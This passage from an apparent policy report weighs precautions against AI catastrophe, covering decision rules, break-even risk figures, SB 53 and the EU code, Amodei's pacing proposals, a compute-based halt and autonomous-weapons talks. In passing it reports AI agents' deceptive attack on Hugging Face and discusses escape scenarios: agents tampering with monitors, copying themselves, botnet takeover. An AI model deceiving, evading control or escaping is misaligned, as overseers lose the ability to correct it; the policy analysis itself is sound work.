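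The table applies both rules, along with expected loss, to a government's choice about AI, using invented losses in trillions of dollars. A pause is costly even if AI is safe, because the country gives up years of benefits. If AI is dangerous, a disaster could still follow once the pause ends, so pausing has a cost then too. Each rule's choice is in bold.

| Choice | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is safe | Expected loss if danger is 5% likely | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
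|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | **5** | 100 | 70 |
| Add safeguards | 45 | 5 | 7 | 45 | **15** |
| Pause for years | 30 | 40 | 39.5 | **40** | 40 |

The three rules give three different answers. Carrying on has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of danger is below about 8 percent. Safeguards have the lowest expected loss from there up to 70 percent, so a government that was sure only that the chance lay between 10 and 60 percent could choose them without a more precise estimate.

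Maximin favours the pause because its worst loss is 40, compared with 45 for safeguards. It would still favour the pause if the loss of 40 were certain and the danger had only a one in a billion chance of being real. Someone who follows maximin is therefore even easier to exploit than Pascal, because a mugger only has to describe a terrible outcome that is possible.

Minimax regret gives a sensible answer here, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change that answer. Suppose the government also considers a permanent ban, with no loss if AI is dangerous and a loss of 90 if it is safe. The ban would be the best choice if AI is dangerous, so the greatest regret from safeguards rises from 15 to 45. The greatest regret from a pause stays at 40, so the rule now selects the pause, even though the losses from safeguards and the pause have not changed.

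The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower form of precaution. He rejects the strong precautionary principle, which tells governments to prevent any activity that might cause serious harm, because almost any choice, including regulation, might do so. But he thinks it can make sense to eliminate the worst case when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign reliable probabilities, provided that doing so does not sacrifice too much or create comparable dangers. In the table, his principle might favor safeguards, since carrying on risks a loss of 100 and a pause gives up a lot. The principle is more reasonable than maximin, but it leaves the government to decide how much sacrifice is too much, which is hard without some idea of the probabilities.

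### The value of waiting

Irreversible losses give an additional reason for caution, because waiting keeps options open. Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits of $10 trillion if it is safe and cause irreversible harm of $100 trillion if it isn't, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has a positive expected value of $4.5 trillion, so a government that had to make a final decision now should allow the release.

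If the government could wait a year, at a cost of $1 trillion of the benefits, and learn for certain whether the system was safe, the expected value would rise to about $8.6 trillion. If it learned nothing during the year and then released the system, the value would fall to about $3.6 trillion. Waiting is worthwhile here only if the year's tests would have at least a 19 percent chance of detecting the danger in a dangerous system. The case for a delay therefore depends on what people would learn from it. Some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, and a pause would also delay studying those.

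If the release were easy to undo, the government could learn by allowing it and watching what happened. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. Autonomous weapons fit this description to some extent, since states can't take them back once they have spread.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Weitzman pointed out that although greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, a country also can't recover a fortune spent on clean technology it turns out not to need. A country that gives up its lead in AI may also be unable to regain it. The value of waiting supports caution only when the disaster would be harder to reverse than the delay.

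### Precautions that carry their own risks

Delaying AI could lead to many deaths if AI would otherwise speed up medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. The delay would save more lives than that, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. People who expect AI to cure many diseases and who put the risk of extinction well below 1 percent can reasonably oppose even a short delay.

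In an earlier paper, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends his model to allow for a pause to work on safety and for growth from other sources. Both possibilities weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people no longer have to choose between dangerous AI now and no progress at all.

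Precaution could also concentrate power. To enforce a worldwide pause, governments would have to know who owns advanced chips and be able to stop people from using them. A ruler could turn the same powers against opponents, and a dictatorship that never fell would also be a lasting catastrophe. If a precaution cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, a 0.1 percent chance that it led to something equally bad would cancel out the benefit.

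The precaution could increase the risk it is meant to reduce, if it lets a careless rival finish first. In that case, it wouldn't be worth taking even if it were free.

Doing nothing also carries risk. If a government leaves AI alone, power may still become concentrated in the hands of whichever company or state gets furthest ahead. An assessment should give side effects a rough probability and size, as it does the original danger.

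### How much the future adds

Some philosophers think extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent all future human lives. If trillions of people could live in the future, a precaution that reduced the risk by one in a million might seem worth almost any sacrifice. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this reasoning usually overstates the value of reducing existential risk.

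His main objection is that later centuries have dangers too. If the chance of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity survives four more centuries on average. Removing this century's danger entirely raises the average to five. If the chance is 1 percent in every century, removing this century's danger raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so people who think the world is very dangerous can't use that belief to argue that safety work is more valuable.

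Thorstad also criticises calculations that assume a small-sounding reduction in the total risk over a very long period. Humanity can have a 1 percent chance of lasting another million years only if the risk averages less than 0.05 percent a century, so raising that chance by one percentage point would be an extraordinary achievement. Many estimates of future population also assume that people will fill all the space available, although birth rates are falling in most of the world.

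The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall sharply. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in each later one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, would add an average of 200 centuries to humanity's future. If the risk stayed at 20 percent in every later century, the same reduction would add only a tenth of a century. AI is one of the better reasons to expect the risk to fall, because well-controlled AI might help prevent wars and pandemics. But that is a guess about a technology nobody has built, and the estimated benefit is 2,000 times larger if the guess is right than if it is wrong.

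Governments can make most of their decisions without settling the dispute about the far future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think the argument from future people is unsuitable for a democracy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. The 0.025 percent break-even figure counted only those people, so Thorstad's objections don't affect it. The dispute matters mainly for precautions too expensive to be justified by saving the present population alone.

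## What to prepare, and at what cost

Some precautions cost so little that a very small chance of disaster would justify them, while others make sense only if disaster is fairly likely. The table ranks five precautions against losing control of AI, using the break-even formula from the previous section and the same loss of 8 billion lives at $1 million each. The first three costs are invented figures for ten years of worldwide spending. The last two count only the deaths that advanced AI could have prevented during the delay, assuming again that it could prevent a tenth of all deaths. On that basis, the cost of pacing corresponds to a delay of ten months, and the cost of a halt to a delay of about eight years.

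| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and acceleration | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| Evaluators inside the companies | $5 billion | 1% | 0.006% |
| Emergency plans | $20 billion | 2% | 0.0125% |
| Limits on the pace of development | $5 trillion | 10% | 0.6% |
| A halt | $50 trillion | 30% | 2.1% |

The share of the risk that each precaution would remove is a guess, but the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent chance of extinction still justifies the first three precautions by a wide margin. Emergency plans would be worth their cost even if they removed only a thirtieth of the assumed share. The 0.38 percent estimate doesn't justify pacing or a halt, but the median AI expert's 3 percent justifies all five precautions.

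### What the law counts as a catastrophe

The threshold for reporting should be low, because the staff time and embarrassment of an unnecessary report matter less than the risk of leaving other companies with the same fault.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. Developers have 15 days to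 report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires them to set their own limits for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code doesn't specify how many deaths make a catastrophe, but it does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

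Forecasters usually ask about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is 16 million times the 50-person threshold in California's SB 53. The low threshold is sensible, because people can learn from disasters of that size and still prevent larger ones. But it may be too high to cover the best warnings. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the duty to report it might depend on whether the agents' deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute.

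Neither set of rules has a numerical threshold for how much AI speeds up a developer's research. The most useful addition would be a confidential yearly figure for how much each company's research compute has grown, which companies already know.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to widen the rules, and proposes five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the first would require a risk assessment when a company begins training a frontier model and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. This would cover unreleased prototypes like the one behind most of the July attack. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea, but warns in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could easily write a report that meets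 the requirement and reveals very little.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who works inside a company can check whether a report is true. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every leading developer give a team of independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

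Evaluators need not wait for a trigger, because they are most useful if they know the company before anything goes wrong. A false alarm from them would take a few days to investigate, unless someone has the power to stop work on their word. Amodei's second principle would give the authorities that power. Government or government-approved testers would examine models, and officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable. A mistake could then delay a company's work by weeks, so he wants officials to follow a clear procedure.

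Anthropic committed in September to working with embedded evaluators and has since begun. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic illustrate the same conflict between outside evaluation and secrecy. A law could ease it by letting evaluators share secrets with a regulator but not the public.

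### Plans for a system that escapes

OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face too late to stop it. In his September essay, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A developer would need help from cloud companies, network operators and several governments to end such an attack, because switching off its own machines would not be enough. They would lose time if they first had to work out who was in charge.

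A good plan would settle beforehand who may shut a system down without asking permission, and what evidence they need. The more harm a mistaken shutdown would do, the stronger the evidence should be. A single alert from a monitor can justify an engineer isolating one suspicious run, because a mistake would waste only a few hours of work. Switching off all its models would cost a developer with annual revenue of $70 billion about $190 million a day, and its customers would lose more. The developer should probably do this only if there are signs that agents have tampered with the monitors or copied themselves elsewhere. Governments would need stronger evidence still before cutting off data centres or parts of the network, because hospitals and power companies may depend on them.

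The company also needs an older model and a set of records that its current agents can't reach, or it may have nothing trustworthy to restart from. Regular drills would test whether these preparations work.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Evaluators and plans are less useful if new models arrive faster than people can examine them. In a June post, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the post as short on specifics. Amodei was more definite in September, when he called for a slower pace because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes that "even an extra year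 or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Embedded evaluators were the first of his three steps. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs government support, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. That may make Chinese cooperation harder to get.

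Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing their research. That would do little to prevent loss of control, since the systems doing the research are the ones most likely to start a capability explosion.

The critics object for different reasons. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all through the head of the company he thinks is winning. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker in June that he didn't believe Anthropic really wanted to slow down, and that there was "zero chance"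 of a slowdown anyway.

By early December, Anthropic had done some of what Giansiracusa doubted. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay did not follow an incident, and quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It says it found and fixed over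 18,000 security issues in its systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

No American law yet requires any of this. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want a bill, though Trump may resist it. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further.

### Whether a speed limit would ban useful research

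AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed. Amodei's fourth principle would instead require a company that has trained a model much more capable than the last to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

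Dean Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, worries about where such rules could lead. He compares the fear of recursive self-improvement with the climate movement, part of which he thinks moved from opposing emissions to opposing energy use and growth. Developers have used AI to improve AI for years. Banning this might delay new medicines and materials, and it would hamper safety work, because companies rely on AI to monitor agents and find weaknesses in their own security. Ball does support embedded evaluators, audits, publication of worrying incidents, and laws that keep people in practical control of AI development.

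His objection is convincing against a general ban but much weaker against a wait of a few months, during which people could still use AI for medical work and do research with older models. But a wait still requires someone to separate safety research from capability research, and Ball notes that work on understanding models can serve both. A company could call almost anything safety work, so evaluators would have to examine what staff actually do with the new model.

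Ball's own requirement that people remain in control is also incomplete. The growth models showed that progress could run away while people still choose the projects, so a rule that depended only on whether humans were in charge might never apply to a company whose models were improving ten times faster than before.

### Whether slowing down would achieve anything

Noah Smith makes the opposite objection, that pacing would do too little. If AI can start a capability explosion once it reaches some threshold, he argues on Noahpinion, it will eventually reach that threshold. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe governments could achieve one. Once an explosion began, alignment research would fall behind and the AI would choose its own values.

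This is a good argument against a slowdown that ends when the explosion starts, but a waiting period has its greatest effect after that point. The table shows how many generations of AI a company could build in a year if each one had to help build the next. The three-week and four-day build times come from the story at the start of the report.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
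|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 21 days | 17 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 days | 91 | 20 | 3.9 |

With a 90-day wait, a company that can build a new generation in four days would build about four a year instead of 91. That would leave time for a thorough three-month test of each one. The wait would slow a company less than this suggests, because it could keep improving its systems with older models. A company might also split one large advance into several small ones, each below the level that triggers a wait, so the rule should count the total gain since the last wait.

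The extra years before an explosion matter too. If AI ends up choosing its own values, its choice will depend heavily on the values it starts with, which people can still influence. By the previous section's figures, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if alignment research during that time lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. Smith doubts that alignment research could make an explosion safe, and nobody can yet prove him wrong. But to conclude that the delay isn't worthwhile, he would need to be confident that two years of research would achieve almost nothing.

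He is right that a rule only restrains those who follow it. A waiting period in the United States would not slow a Chinese developer or an AI system that had already escaped.

### A halt

A halt would have to cover every country able to build advanced AI. Keep the Future Human, a plan for preventing superintelligence, proposes enforcing a halt through global limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Advanced chips would need regular permission to keep working, so the authorities could turn off a model by withholding permission. Developers could also prove cryptographically how much computation they had used for training.

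A reasonable trigger would be strong evidence that leading systems were trying to take control, or that no developer could tell whether its own systems were doing so. If governments acted on a false alarm, the world might lose years of medical progress, and whoever controlled the permissions would gain enormous power for no good reason. The case for acting also fails if one major country refuses to join, because acting could then leave the risk unchanged or even increase it.

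Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build AI first and he believes it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that he gives no reason to think the company would notice in time, and asks whether he would still object if every country took part. People who would object to a halt can still support research into chip controls that make one possible, because developing the controls requires far smaller sacrifices than halting. The research would have to start long before anyone needed the controls, since most of the world's chips don't have them.

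### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

For autonomous weapons, most proposals combine a ban on some systems with limits on the others. A News reports that the ICRC wants states to prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that directly target people. Under such a ban, an army could not own a swarm that hunts soldiers by their body heat, even if it planned to use the swarm carefully. A navy could keep its automatic guns under regulation, but the rules might allow them to fire only at incoming missiles, limit where and for how long they could operate, and require a crew able to stop them.

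A ban is clearer than limits on use, and it can make a whole class of weapon shameful to own. But inspectors may be unable to tell a banned drone from a permitted one if the forbidden feature is software. Violations of limits on use are in some ways easier to notice, since people may see a weapon that roams for hours outside a battle zone. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, either policy would still have reduced military effectiveness somewhat, for example by making drones turn back when jammed. A country that kept the rules while its enemy ignored them would be at a much greater disadvantage.

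### Five days in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. In November, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating. Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted them to negotiate a new protocol within a year.

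The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November but stalled on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then weakened. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the proposed protocol had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by two in the morning the plan was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". At about half past three, the states dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

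A group of experts now has two years to draft an international pact on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Every party must agree, so any one can block the result. The Swiss president of the conference said the work would establish which weapons international law already allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

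Neither Russia nor the United States has publicly explained its position in much detail, so most of what is known comes from other delegations. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Diplomats told Le Poidevin (2026) that Washington prefers guidelines because it says the existing laws of war already govern these weapons (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. Those laws do apply, as every state at the talks accepts, but they don't specify how much an officer must know about what a weapon will hit before releasing it. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Ukraine, which depends on drones more than any other country, was open to a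 protocol, according to LB.ua.

The figure of 163 states overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. About 100 states want binding rules. They could write a treaty without the others, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The bans still made these weapons rarer for many years, but five European countries decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would probably do more to protect civilians in smaller wars than to prevent a clash between great powers.

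### Human control of nuclear weapons

To guard against the worst outcome of such a clash, governments would give up least by promising to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. A government that makes this promise loses almost nothing if the danger is imaginary, since its leaders may still use AI to check a warning of attack. The main exception is a government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders, because it may want a system that retaliates without them.

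Neither the United States nor China appears to have withdrawn the 2024 statement, and the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026 is consistent with it. But the statement is not a treaty, it does not define human control, and neither side can verify that the other complies. It also doesn't cover the early-warning software used to warn leaders that an attack has begun, or the conventional drones that might destroy a warning radar. An agreement to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear warning systems would address the danger from drones, and each side could check compliance by watching where the other's drones flew.
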